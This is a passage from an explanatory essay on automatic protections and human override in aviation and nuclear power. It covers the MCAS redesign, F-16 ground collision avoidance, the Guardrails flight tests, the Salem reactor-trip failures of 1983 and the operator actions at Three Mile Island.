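KNKT listed nine contributing factors without ranking them. They include the incorrect assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the missing guidance and alert, and the miscalibrated replacement sensor. The last factor covers the crew, whose difficulties with manual flying, checklists and communication had already appeared in training. The committee's chairman, however, told reporters that "everything points back to the manufacturer", according to The Phnom Penh Post. Boeing (2019) praised the investigation and expressed sympathy for the families.

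The Ethiopian investigation was more one-sided. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a bad angle-of-attack reading. Africanews (2022) reported that the head of the investigation also criticized Boeing for not disclosing the problems with MCAS early enough.

The US and French investigators, who had taken part in the inquiry, objected to the report. NTSB (2023) criticized it for paying too little attention to human performance, and said the left sensor had most likely hit a bird, while the Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, both agencies published their comments separately because Ethiopia had left them out of the report, which the agencies considered a breach of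 international rules. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the accident, but reports that some people involved in the inquiry thought the pilots' performance had mattered even more.

National interest may explain some of this disagreement, since Ethiopian Airlines is state-owned and the NTSB represented the country that designed and certified the aircraft. But France had no obvious reason to protect Airbus's main competitor, so its support for the objection carries some weight. The Ethiopian crew did leave the thrust high, cut the motor before trimming, and turn it back on without trimming fully.

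These mistakes do not excuse the design, because an override is supposed to work for ordinary crews under stress, with the stick shaker going and instruments that contradict each other. Boeing had never tested that combination. The crew's performance is a good reason to improve training, but it is also evidence that the assessment overestimated how well crews would respond.

### The changes to MCAS

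After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, by Flightradar24's count. Boeing changed MCAS in three ways, which KNKT describes:

- The computers compare both angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.
- It can never move the stabilizer further than the pilot can counteract with the column.

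The first change would have kept MCAS from acting on either accident flight, since the sensors disagreed by 21 degrees on one and by as much as 59 on the other. The other two changes matter if both sensors are wrong in the same way, as when two froze together on the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao. Pilots would then have to hold the nose up against a single, limited nose-down movement, and they could do this without knowing its cause.

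When two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, the computers cannot determine which one is wrong. Bergstra and Burgess (2020) argue in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* that the right way to use two sensors depends on whether it is worse to miss a high angle or to report one falsely. If MCAS were needed to prevent stalls, it should act when either sensor showed a high angle. If it only adjusted the feel of the controls, it should act only when both did.

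| MCAS acts on | False intervention | Missed intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *f* | *m* |
| Either of two | about 2*f* | *m*² |
| Both of two | *f*² | about 2*m* |

Boeing's redesign belongs in the last row because it allows more missed interventions in exchange for far fewer false ones. That is reasonable if the aircraft is safe without MCAS, and EASA concluded from its own flight tests that the MAX is stable and does not tend to pitch up when MCAS is off. Bergstra and Burgess thought that pilots should practice flying with MCAS off, and would have preferred a third sensor so that MCAS could keep working as long as two sensors agreed.

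The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. It required the new software, a working disagreement alert on every aircraft, changes to the stabilizer wiring, and simulator training for pilots, which Boeing had set out to avoid.

One bad sensor can still set off the stick shaker and cause a false airspeed reading on one side. European and Canadian regulators therefore let crews silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. In December 2022 the US Congress went further and required the MAX to have a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings, and a "synthetic" angle of attack, which computers calculate from other data as a check on the two vanes.

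The deadlines for these improvements depend on when the FAA certifies the 737-10, the longest version of the MAX. New aircraft must have them one year after certification, and aircraft already in service three years after. The FAA had not certified the 737-10 by the end of 2025, so the deadline for the existing fleet cannot fall before 2029. Until that deadline, airlines can legally fly a MAX with only the two vanes and the comparison between them.

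## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters in September 2014. The system takes over the controls only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies the recovery, and returns control to the pilot within seconds. Because the pilot can cancel the recovery, Auto GCAS is not a hard limit like those on an Airbus. Unlike a Boeing soft limit, however, it can fly the aircraft when the pilot is unconscious.

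Air Force Magazine reports that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths were caused by flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot was disoriented or had passed out. The Air Force had already tried six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Pilots ignored or switched off warnings that came too early, and unconscious pilots could not respond. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research showing that a pilot who blacks out from g-forces is incapacitated for about 28 seconds.

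### Waiting until almost no time is left

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, the system locates the aircraft by GPS and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead, and keeps the highest point at each distance. It also predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began immediately. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* lists the stages of this recovery as a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. If the predicted path would hit the terrain, the autopilot starts the recovery.

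The system measures its margin in time because no single altitude would work for every dive. By the pull-out formula used earlier for the Airbus load limit, a jet at 250 meters per second (about 485 knots) that pulls 5 g loses about 24 meters from a 10-degree dive and 750 meters from a 60-degree dive. A trigger set high enough for the steep dive would go off constantly in low-level flight. Popular Science reported that the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground in two saves over Nevada in 2020.

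Engineers use the term available reaction time for how much longer a recovery could wait and still clear the ground. They tested how much of this margin pilots wanted by having them dive at terrain in different conditions and pull up by hand when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe the result as a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it would work.

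Pilots did not want to go below about 1.5 seconds, and the system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. The 1.5 seconds must be reaction time, although Air Force Magazine describes it as time to impact. At the speed above, a jet in a 30-degree dive is only 188 meters up 1.5 seconds before impact, and a 5-g pull-out needs 210 meters of height.

A pilot who sees the ground coming will therefore usually pull up at least 0.7 seconds before the system would act. The automatic pull-up also has to be about as hard as the pilot's own, because a gentler one would have to start sooner, while the pilot could still reasonably plan to wait and pull harder.

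### Three priorities and an override

The designers ranked their aims in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Because avoiding collisions comes last, the system does nothing when it cannot determine that acting will help. The designers accepted more missed interventions to reduce the number of false ones. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source software of this kind, describes a system that inhibits itself when it cannot verify its attitude data, because a recovery based on false data might fly the aircraft into the ground.

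Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move together as the margin before activation shrinks, and a warning sounds just before the system takes over. A conscious pilot can pull harder than the autopilot does. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic maneuver would have. Pilots can also override a recovery or switch the system off in flight.

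In early flight tests, crews started with at least 4 seconds of reaction time and worked down to 3, 2 and 1.5, stopping when they reached their comfort limit. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by the fall of 2010. After that, according to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers adjusted the path predictions, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot's interface, partly to reduce nuisance activations.

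Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the biggest reason they trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warned that pilots might trust the system too much and fly more aggressively, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could safely go. The crew at Habsheim used the Airbus limit in much the same way.

Late activation also affects the rule for allowing an override. The danger is almost always real when the system acts, so *p* is close to 1, which would normally favor denying the override. But *w*, the chance that the pilot wrongly cancels a needed recovery, is probably very small, because an unconscious pilot cannot cancel anything and one who can see the ground also wants to climb. The override therefore adds little risk, and it lets the pilot stop a harmful recovery in rare cases, such as an error in the terrain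 map or a pull-up into another aircraft. The main exception is a disoriented pilot who is awake and convinced that the recovery is wrong, as the crew of China Airlines 006 were convinced that their instruments were wrong.

### Pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, published by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. Neither page gives a date for its count. The Air Force originally predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service.

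In 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, flying another F-16, kept radioing the student to recover. The student was less than four seconds from the ground when the collision avoidance system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it up. The instructor did not know whether the student or the system had recovered the aircraft until they watched the recording after the flight.

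These counts are better evidence than counts of how often the Airbus protections activated, because a pilot with half a second left has little chance of recovering unaided. People can still disagree about what counts as a save. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves on the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system, while Lockheed counts one.

The FAA VAIL Project says that no F-16 with the system had flown into terrain in more than eight years of service. The Air Force laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

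### What airliners have

Airline pilots objected in 1999 to automatic terrain recovery in airliners. The pilots' union argues against hard limits in general because designers cannot foresee every contingency, but this argument is weaker against a system that pilots can cancel. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, has since urged the industry to consider Auto GCAS more widely, though it acknowledges that pilots insist on final authority. Airliners still rely on terrain awareness and warning systems, which sound an alarm and leave the escape maneuver to the crew.

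Delaying an automatic recovery as long as a fighter does would be harder in an airliner. In a shallow dive, the height lost in a pull-out is roughly proportional to 1 / (*n* − 1), so a 2-g recovery needs about four times the height of a 5-g one. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, note that certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. An airline pilot can pull harder than that, so might think an automatic recovery started too early. Large aircraft also climb less well than fighters, so they may need to turn away from a mountain instead of climbing over it. LeClair and colleagues found in early flight tests that a choice of escape paths reduced the g needed to avoid nuisance activations.

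In their FAA-sponsored study, LeClair and colleagues propose a way to certify the system on light aircraft first, with a manual disconnect. They would judge the system by a risk ratio, the number of collisions with it, including any it causes, divided by the number without it. If a fleet would otherwise have 100 crashes, and the system fails to prevent 10 and causes 5, the ratio is 0.15. Citing the FAA's review of the 737 MAX, they argue that showing how many crashes a system prevents is not enough.

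Nuisance activations are the harder problem on light aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version of NASA's software in more than 60,000 simulated situations, and it prevented 98.5% of collisions. When they ran it on recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have activated unnecessarily on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where pilots fly toward the ground on purpose. That is at least 0.8 nuisance activations per flight hour, while LeClair and colleagues proposed a goal of one per 1,000 hours in cruise. LeClair and colleagues reported few nuisance activations in their own 53 test flights with related software.

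### Guardrails: sharing control near a limit

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment, then takes over completely. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a more gradual method on VISTA, a modified F-16 whose computers can run experimental flight controls. Flights from Edwards Air Force Base between September 9 and 20, 2024, completed all 14 test points.

The method uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. If the controls never let the number fall below zero, an aircraft that starts safe stays safe. Height above an altitude floor would be too simple a choice, because a jet just above the floor in a steep dive cannot avoid crossing it. Guardrails instead predicts what would happen if a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, began now. The number, *h*, is the smallest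 safety margin along that path, including whether the aircraft reaches a safe state at the end. Guardrails then blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*).

λ rises from close to 0 far from the limit, where the pilot is in control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup maneuver is in control. The constant β sets how close to the limit the aircraft gets before λ rises much. For example, when λ is 0.7, a pilot command of 0.5 g and a backup command of 1.5 g combine into a command of 1.2 g.

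In the altitude test, the engineers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed inside both limits. The pilot always kept some control, because λ never reached 1. When the pilot turned back from the ceiling, λ quickly fell to zero.

While the pilot pushed against a limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as λ fluctuated. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to. Guardrails also began acting relatively far from the floor. By the standard used for Auto GCAS, a fighter pilot might call such an early, mild intervention a nuisance. But barrier functions can also be designed for late, forceful recoveries. One by Altunkaya and Özkol avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated F-16 dives.

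Other tests combined altitude limits with a geofence, a virtual boundary around an area of airspace. Near the boundary, λ came close to 1, and the aircraft flew along the boundary while the pilot tried to roll toward it. Guardrails thus acted almost as a hard limit, but the pilot could still disengage the whole system, and did so to end one test. When the engineers set load-factor limits of 0.2 and 4 g, the aircraft exceeded them by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited only the commanded load factor, and the aircraft's actual response was more complicated than the system's simplified model. The model also assumed an angle of attack of zero. After the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, Singletary and colleagues suggested adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

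They present Guardrails as a supervisor for both AI and human pilots, and VISTA can fly under AI control. But they reported no tests with an automated or learned controller, and a human pilot gave the commands in every flight. Their mathematical guarantee requires only that the commands vary smoothly enough with the aircraft's state, so in principle it could apply to many learned controllers, but it does not cover differences between the model and the real aircraft, like those behind the g overshoots. The human pilot challenged the limits for minutes at a time, while a learned controller flying for thousands of hours could encounter those differences far more often.

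## Reactor trips and the failures at Salem in 1983

Unlike an F-16 pilot, who can cancel an automatic recovery partway through, reactor operators cannot stop control rods that are already falling, though they can drop the rods at any time. Regulators have written this arrangement into their rules, and it works only if the automatic trip is reliable. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the automatic trip failed twice in four days in February 1983, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

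### From sensor to falling rods

Salem has pressurized-water reactors. Pumps push hot water from the core through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. If a steam generator loses its feedwater, its level falls and the core starts to lose its means of getting rid of heat. A typical protection system then works as follows:

1. Several sensors, often four, measure the water level. Each belongs to its own channel, with separate wiring and power.
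2. Each channel compares its reading with a set point. If the level is too low, an electronic switch in that channel changes state.
3. Two independent sets of logic count the channels. If at least two of the four call for a trip, each set cuts the voltage to a coil in its own circuit breaker.
4. Without that voltage, a latch releases and a lever lifts the bar that opens the breaker.
5. The open breaker cuts the power to the mechanisms that hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in within two or three seconds.

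The two breakers are in series, so either one can drop the rods. The system needs electricity to keep the reactor running, so a power cut or a broken wire also causes a trip. Engineers call this a fail-safe design.

### Two votes out of four

Designers have to choose how many of the four channels must agree to trip the reactor. A single faulty sensor could shut down the plant if one channel were enough, or prevent a trip if all four had to agree.

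Let *q* be the chance that a channel misses a real danger, and *f* the chance that it calls for a trip when nothing is wrong. With two-out-of-four voting, the system misses a real danger only if at least three channels do, and trips falsely only if at least two channels are wrong together. If the channels fail independently,

missed trip = 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴

false trip = 6*f*²(1 − *f*)² + 4*f*³(1 − *f*) + *f*⁴.

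The table sets both *q* and *f* at 1%, which is much worse than a real channel but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Channels that must agree | Missed trips per million real dangers | False trips per million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.01 | 39,404 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 | 592 |
| 3 of 4 | 592 | 4 |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 298 |

Two-out-of-four voting makes a missed trip about 150 times less likely than a false one, which suits a reactor because a missed trip does far more harm. It also lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing, because the other three can still work as a two-out-of-three system.

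Now suppose 1% of a channel's failures to respond have a cause that disables all four channels, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeats on each. Such shared causes add 0.01 × 0.01, or 100 missed trips per million, to the 4 from independent failures. More channels of the same kind would not help, as with the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao.

Reactor designers have a partial remedy because most accidents disturb several quantities at once. A loss of feedwater, for example, also raises the temperature and pressure of the water in the core, and separate sensors can trip the reactor on those. But all of these signals go to the same two breakers.

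### Operators may start a trip but not stop it

Operators can trip the reactor with a switch that does not depend on the voting logic. Stopping a protective action is harder. IEEE 603, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for reactor safety systems, requires that once an action has started, automatically or by hand, the intended sequence continues to completion. Returning the system to normal must then take a deliberate step, so the reactor does not restart if the trip signal clears by itself. The breakers stay open until somebody closes them, and the operators then have to raise the rods gradually.

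The standard still lets designers provide for deliberate intervention, and operators can stop safety injection, as they did at Three Mile Island.

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 50.55a(h), makes the standard binding. According to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), applications filed since May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition. Older plants can instead meet the standard's predecessor, IEEE 279, and those with construction permits from before 1971 can keep to their original licensing basis. IEEE 279 already defined a protective function to include the "initiation and completion" of the action.

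The NRC proposed in December 2025 to adopt the 2018 edition, and a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave October 26, 2026, as the publication date for the final rule. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency has since proposed a much broader overhaul of its regulations for both existing and new reactors.

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, SSR-2/1, a plant's design must prevent operators from compromising the protection system but must not counteract correct operator actions in an accident. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which actions will be correct.

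The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's Safety Assessment Principles similarly state that staff should be able to start a safety system but not to negate its correct action. By convention, designers also do not rely on operator action during roughly the first 30 minutes of a fault. Operators may act sooner, but the automatic systems must be able to keep the plant safe for that long without them. By contrast, Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on pilots to respond within three seconds.

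Operators can bypass some protections when the plant's condition makes them unnecessary or unhelpful. During startup, for example, they can block certain trips that would otherwise prevent the reactor from reaching power. IEEE 603 requires the system to prevent such a bypass when conditions do not permit it. If conditions change while a bypass is in place, the system must remove the bypass, restore the permitted conditions or start the protective action. The crew at Habsheim, by contrast, could inhibit alpha-floor and then fly into the situation it was meant for.

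### Two failures in four days

Each trip breaker at Salem had two devices that could open it. An undervoltage attachment worked when its coil lost power, and a shunt trip worked when its coil received power. The manual switch operated both, but automatic signals went only to the undervoltage attachment.

Dircks (1983), the NRC's executive director for operations, describes earlier problems with the attachments in *Salem Restart Status Report*. In August 1982, a breaker on Unit 2 failed a test. On January 6, 1983, Unit 2 received a valid trip signal and only one of its two breakers opened, which was enough to drop the rods. Mechanics then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 under the supervision of a representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer. Both Unit 1 breakers opened normally on February 20.

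Two days later, Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power when a transfer between electrical supplies failed. This set off many alarms and stopped some equipment, and the water level in the steam generators fell. After assessing the plant for 20 to 30 seconds, the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator, who was unfamiliar with the switch, pulled its handle off and had to put it back. At almost the same time, the low water level produced an automatic trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The manual trip worked about three seconds later.

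The plant's staff investigated why they had needed a manual trip but did not notice that the automatic trip had failed, and they restarted the reactor. On February 25, at 12% power, low water again produced a trip signal, and again neither breaker opened. This time the operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds after the signal.

They did so because of the plant's condition, and recognized only about 30 minutes later that the automatic trip had failed. Under the British convention, safety must not depend on operator action for roughly that long. The next day, in response to questions from the NRC, the company rechecked the computer printout from February 22 and found the earlier failure.

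*Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, an NRC paper, describes the 1983 failures at Salem as the first failures of a US commercial reactor to trip automatically on a valid signal. Neither event damaged the plant.

### Stuck latches

The electrical part of the fail-safe design worked and the coils lost their voltage, but the latches then stuck. Dircks listed dust, corrosion, poor lubrication, wear and nicked surfaces as possible contributors, and considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause. The attachment's lever had to lift the breaker's trip bar, which should have taken no more than 31 ounces of force. Consultants measured 28 to 30 ounces on five of Salem's breakers and 38 on a sixth. They also found that friction in a worn attachment could reduce its lever's force.

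Testing may have made the wear worse. The plant tested each undervoltage attachment every two months and also operated the breakers every week with the shunt trip, and the vibration may have nicked the latches. The NRC staff objected to the weekly tests, and the company made them monthly.

Nobody had run a preventive maintenance program on the breakers since they were installed. The breakers were missing from the plant's master equipment list, and the work orders for the January repair classified it as unrelated to safety. Quality assurance staff therefore did not review the work, which did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations.

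The second breaker gave much less protection than it would have if the two breakers failed independently, because both had the same kind of attachment and the same neglected maintenance. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis, assumes that one half of the trip system fails in 1.5 of every 1,000 demands, and that when it does, the other half has a 19% chance of failing too. Both halves would then fail in about 2.8 of every 10,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about 2 of every million.

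### How much the operators added

The NRC analysis estimates that, with both breakers stuck, each event had about a 0.23% chance of damaging the core. It assumes a 10% chance that operators would not trip the reactor by hand, and about a 2.3% chance that the remaining defenses would then fail. The estimate may be too high, because the model did not account for the reactor's low power during both events.

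The operators were a valuable backup, but their successful manual trip on February 22 also hid the fault. If it had come 30 seconds after the automatic signal instead of three, the staff would have been more likely to notice that the breakers had not opened. The company had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip before restarting. The Christian Science Monitor's *A-panel reports on failure at plant in New Jersey* (1983) says that company executives blamed the review process and an inexperienced operator.

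On February 25, the control room displays showed that the system had signaled a trip, but the operators neither understood nor trusted the displays. They had some reason for doubt, since later tests showed that a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could set off the reactor-trip alarm without fully starting a trip. The plant's procedure did not call for tripping the reactor on that alarm alone. Dircks judged the operators' response time reasonable given the poor procedure and training.

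A worse accident would have limited how long the operators could safely take. The NRC calculated that if a reactor loses all its feedwater and fails to trip, the pressure stays within design limits as long as the turbine trips within about 90 seconds. Stopping the turbine conserves the water left in the steam generators. But at least one Salem operator questioned whether to stop it before confirming that the reactor had tripped, because the turbine also helps remove heat.

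### What the NRC changed

Before the restart, the NRC required new attachments, a better maintenance procedure and a formal review after every trip. It also required operators to trip the reactor by hand whenever the displays showed a demand for a trip, without first assessing the plant. The staff accepted that this would cause some unneeded trips. The company retrained 56 people, but when the NRC sampled five of their exam papers, only one correctly listed the seven steps for a manual trip, which operators were supposed to know by heart.

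The NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* notes. In July 1983, the NRC sent wider requirements to all US reactor owners in Generic Letter 83-28, which its *Issue 75* summarizes. Owners had to analyze unplanned shutdowns before restarting, classify trip equipment correctly, and test it after maintenance. At reactors made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox, automatic signals also had to operate the shunt trip.

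That change let the automatic system use the device that had worked for Salem's operators. The two devices work on opposite electrical principles, so they are less likely to fail together, but both still open the same breaker.

Another rule covered cases where the rods do not fall at all. The NRC had already been working on such failures, and its staff recommended a final rule in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*. The resulting 1984 regulation, 10 CFR 50.62, requires pressurized-water reactors to have separate equipment that automatically trips the turbine and starts auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply to the steam generators, so that operators no longer have to be the only defense in those 90 seconds.

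The 2018 edition of IEEE 603 adds a separate clause on common-cause failure, which the 1991 edition lacked. The clause requires designers to address shared failures that could defeat a safety function. NRC policy already required this, so the change is smaller than it looks.

### Why a reactor suits hard protection

Hard protection suits a reactor better than an aircraft because stopping the chain reaction is nearly always safer than letting it continue. In the rule for deciding whether to allow an override, *F*, the harm from a false intervention, is therefore very small compared with *M*, the harm from a missed one.

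In the earlier stall example, a false intervention did a tenth of the harm of a missed one, and denying pilots the override was worthwhile up to a limit of 2.5 false interventions for each real danger. If an unneeded reactor trip does a ten-thousandth of the harm of a missed one, the same calculation raises the limit to 2,500. Operators who judged no better than those pilots should therefore not be able to cancel a trip, even if almost every trip were unneeded.

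A shut-down reactor also gives its operators time to find out what went wrong. If they suspect a false trip, they can leave the rods in the core while technicians check the channels. The commander of the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao, by contrast, had to hold the stick back for most of an hour while the crew and technicians looked for the faulty sensors.

The pilots' union's argument that designers cannot foresee every emergency is also weaker for reactor trips. How far an aircraft should pitch up or down depends on its speed, its height and what is in front of it. But dropping the rods is the right response to a loss of feedwater, a power surge or an earthquake, so designers do not have to predict which one will happen. They must still make sure that inserting the rods reduces power, and at Chernobyl it increased power at first.

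### The costs of a trip

A common approximation for the heat that radioactive decay still produces after a trip is

*P* / *P*₀ = 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)],

where *P*₀ is the power before the trip, *t* is the time since the trip and *T* is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. A reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year still gives off about 190 megawatts one second after a trip, 32 after an hour and 14 after a day. At one hour, that is enough to boil away about 14 kilograms of water every second.

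The plant therefore needs working pumps, valves and power after every trip, even an unnecessary one. The NRC's model of Salem assumes that auxiliary feedwater fails about 4 of every 10,000 times it is called on, though operators may be able to restore it. Other equipment can also malfunction. During the February 22 event, a coolant pump stopped for no apparent reason, safety injection started, and two relief valves opened as the pressure rose.

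Trips also put wear on the plant. Sudden changes in temperature and pressure stress thick metal parts such as the reactor vessel and its nozzles, and designers allow for only a limited number of these changes over the plant's life. This is one reason not to use one-out-of-four voting, even though it would miss fewer real dangers.

A trip also takes a large power station off the grid without warning. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant loses $960,000 of output in a day. Owners therefore have a financial reason to avoid trips, and operators may feel some pressure to wait before starting one by hand. An automatic trip does not depend on the operators' willingness to accept that loss.

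Grid operators keep spare capacity to cover the loss of one large plant, but a disturbance can trip several reactors at once. Nine US reactors tripped in the August 2003 blackout in eastern North America. Such a disturbance can also cut off the outside electricity that normally runs a reactor's cooling pumps, and the plant must then rely on its own emergency generators.

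## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Unit 1

At Salem, the automatic trip failed, and the operators shut the reactor down themselves. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor tripped and emergency water started to flow, but the operators turned most of it off. At Chernobyl in 1986, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the control rods increased the power as they began to move. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, Unit 1 shut down correctly after an earthquake, but when it later lost electricity, an automatic system closed the valves that supplied its cooling.

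### A full gauge on an emptying reactor

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. John Kemeny, who chaired the US presidential commission that investigated the accident, called the fault "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979).

Three Mile Island, like Salem, had pressurized-water reactors. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of water with steam above it, keeps the reactor's pressure high enough to stop the rest of the water from boiling. When the feedwater stopped, the reactor's water warmed and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened as designed but then stuck open. The times below come from the preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979).

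| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–6 s | Relief valve opens |
| 9–12 s | Reactor trips on high pressure |
| 12–15 s | Pressure falls far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stays open |
| 1 min | Water level in the pressurizer starts to rise |
| 2 min | Safety injection starts on low pressure |
| 4 min 30 s | Operators stop one injection pump |
| 6 min | Water in the reactor system starts to boil |
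| 10 min 30 s | Operators stop a second injection pump |
| 11–12 min | Operators restart a pump, but later run the injection only intermittently |
| 1 h 15 min to 1 h 40 min | Operators turn off the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating |
| 1 h 45 min to 2 h | Core starts to heat up |
| About 2 h 20 min | Operators close another valve and stop the leak |

About half of the core melted. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* says that nobody was injured or killed and that the radioactive release was too small to have discernible direct health effects.

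The operators cut the injection because the water level in the pressurizer was rising, which normally means the system has too much water. But the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As steam escaped there, the pressure fell until water in the rest of the system boiled, and the steam this produced pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level gauge went off the top of its scale while the reactor was losing water.

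The reactor vessel had no water level gauge. According to the NRC, the staff assumed that the core was covered as long as the pressurizer had enough water. They also had no reason to suspect that the relief valve was open, because the control room instruments indicated that it was closed. But the indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

The automatic system acted on better evidence than the operators did. It had started the injection because the pressure was low, and they stopped it because the level was high. Both readings were correct, but the level no longer showed how much water the reactor had.

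### Why their training led them there

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the operators had been conditioned to maintain a specified level in the pressurizer and worried about the plant "going solid", or filling completely with water. Going solid is dangerous because water, unlike steam, hardly compresses, so a system without steam cannot easily absorb the water's expansion as it warms. At normal operating temperature, warming the trapped water by 1 °C would raise its pressure by roughly 150 pounds per square inch, and warming it by 2 °C could open the safety valves.

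Operators had also trained mainly for large pipe breaks, which the NRC had focused on. A large break usually empties the pressurizer, so pressure and water level fall together. A small leak at the top of the pressurizer makes the pressure fall while the water level rises, and the crew's training had not prepared them for that.

Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant of the same make in Ohio, had faced nearly the same problem in September 1977. Their relief valve stuck open, the level rose and they stopped the injection. However, their reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Derivan, who worked at Davis-Besse, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The fact that two crews made the same mistake supports this defense. The Kemeny Commission agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been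 minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause.

### Would a bar on stopping the injection have saved the core?

Full injection of cooling water would almost certainly have prevented the core damage at Three Mile Island. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have done so even with the relief valve stuck open. The operators had reduced the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

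Unit 2 produced about 2,770 megawatts of heat at full power. If it had been running for three months, the decay-heat formula given earlier gives about 28 megawatts one hour after the trip, enough to heat and boil away about 10 kilograms of cold injection water every second. The pumps deliver about 63 kilograms a second at 1,000 gallons a minute, but only about 6 at 100 gallons a minute, less than the decay heat could boil away. The steam generators also removed some heat while the main coolant pumps were running, which helps explain why the core did not overheat sooner.

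For this kind of leak, the chance of a wrong override (*w* in the earlier rule) must have been high at every plant with the same training and instruments. A crew that understood the leak would have left the pumps on, so a bar on turning them off would not have hindered that crew.

A permanent bar would have carried other risks, because safety injection, unlike a reactor trip, can do serious harm if it continues for too long:

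- If the injection starts by mistake and nothing is leaking, it can fill the pressurizer within several minutes and push water through valves meant mainly for steam. A valve may then stick open and create the leak that the injection was supposed to remedy.
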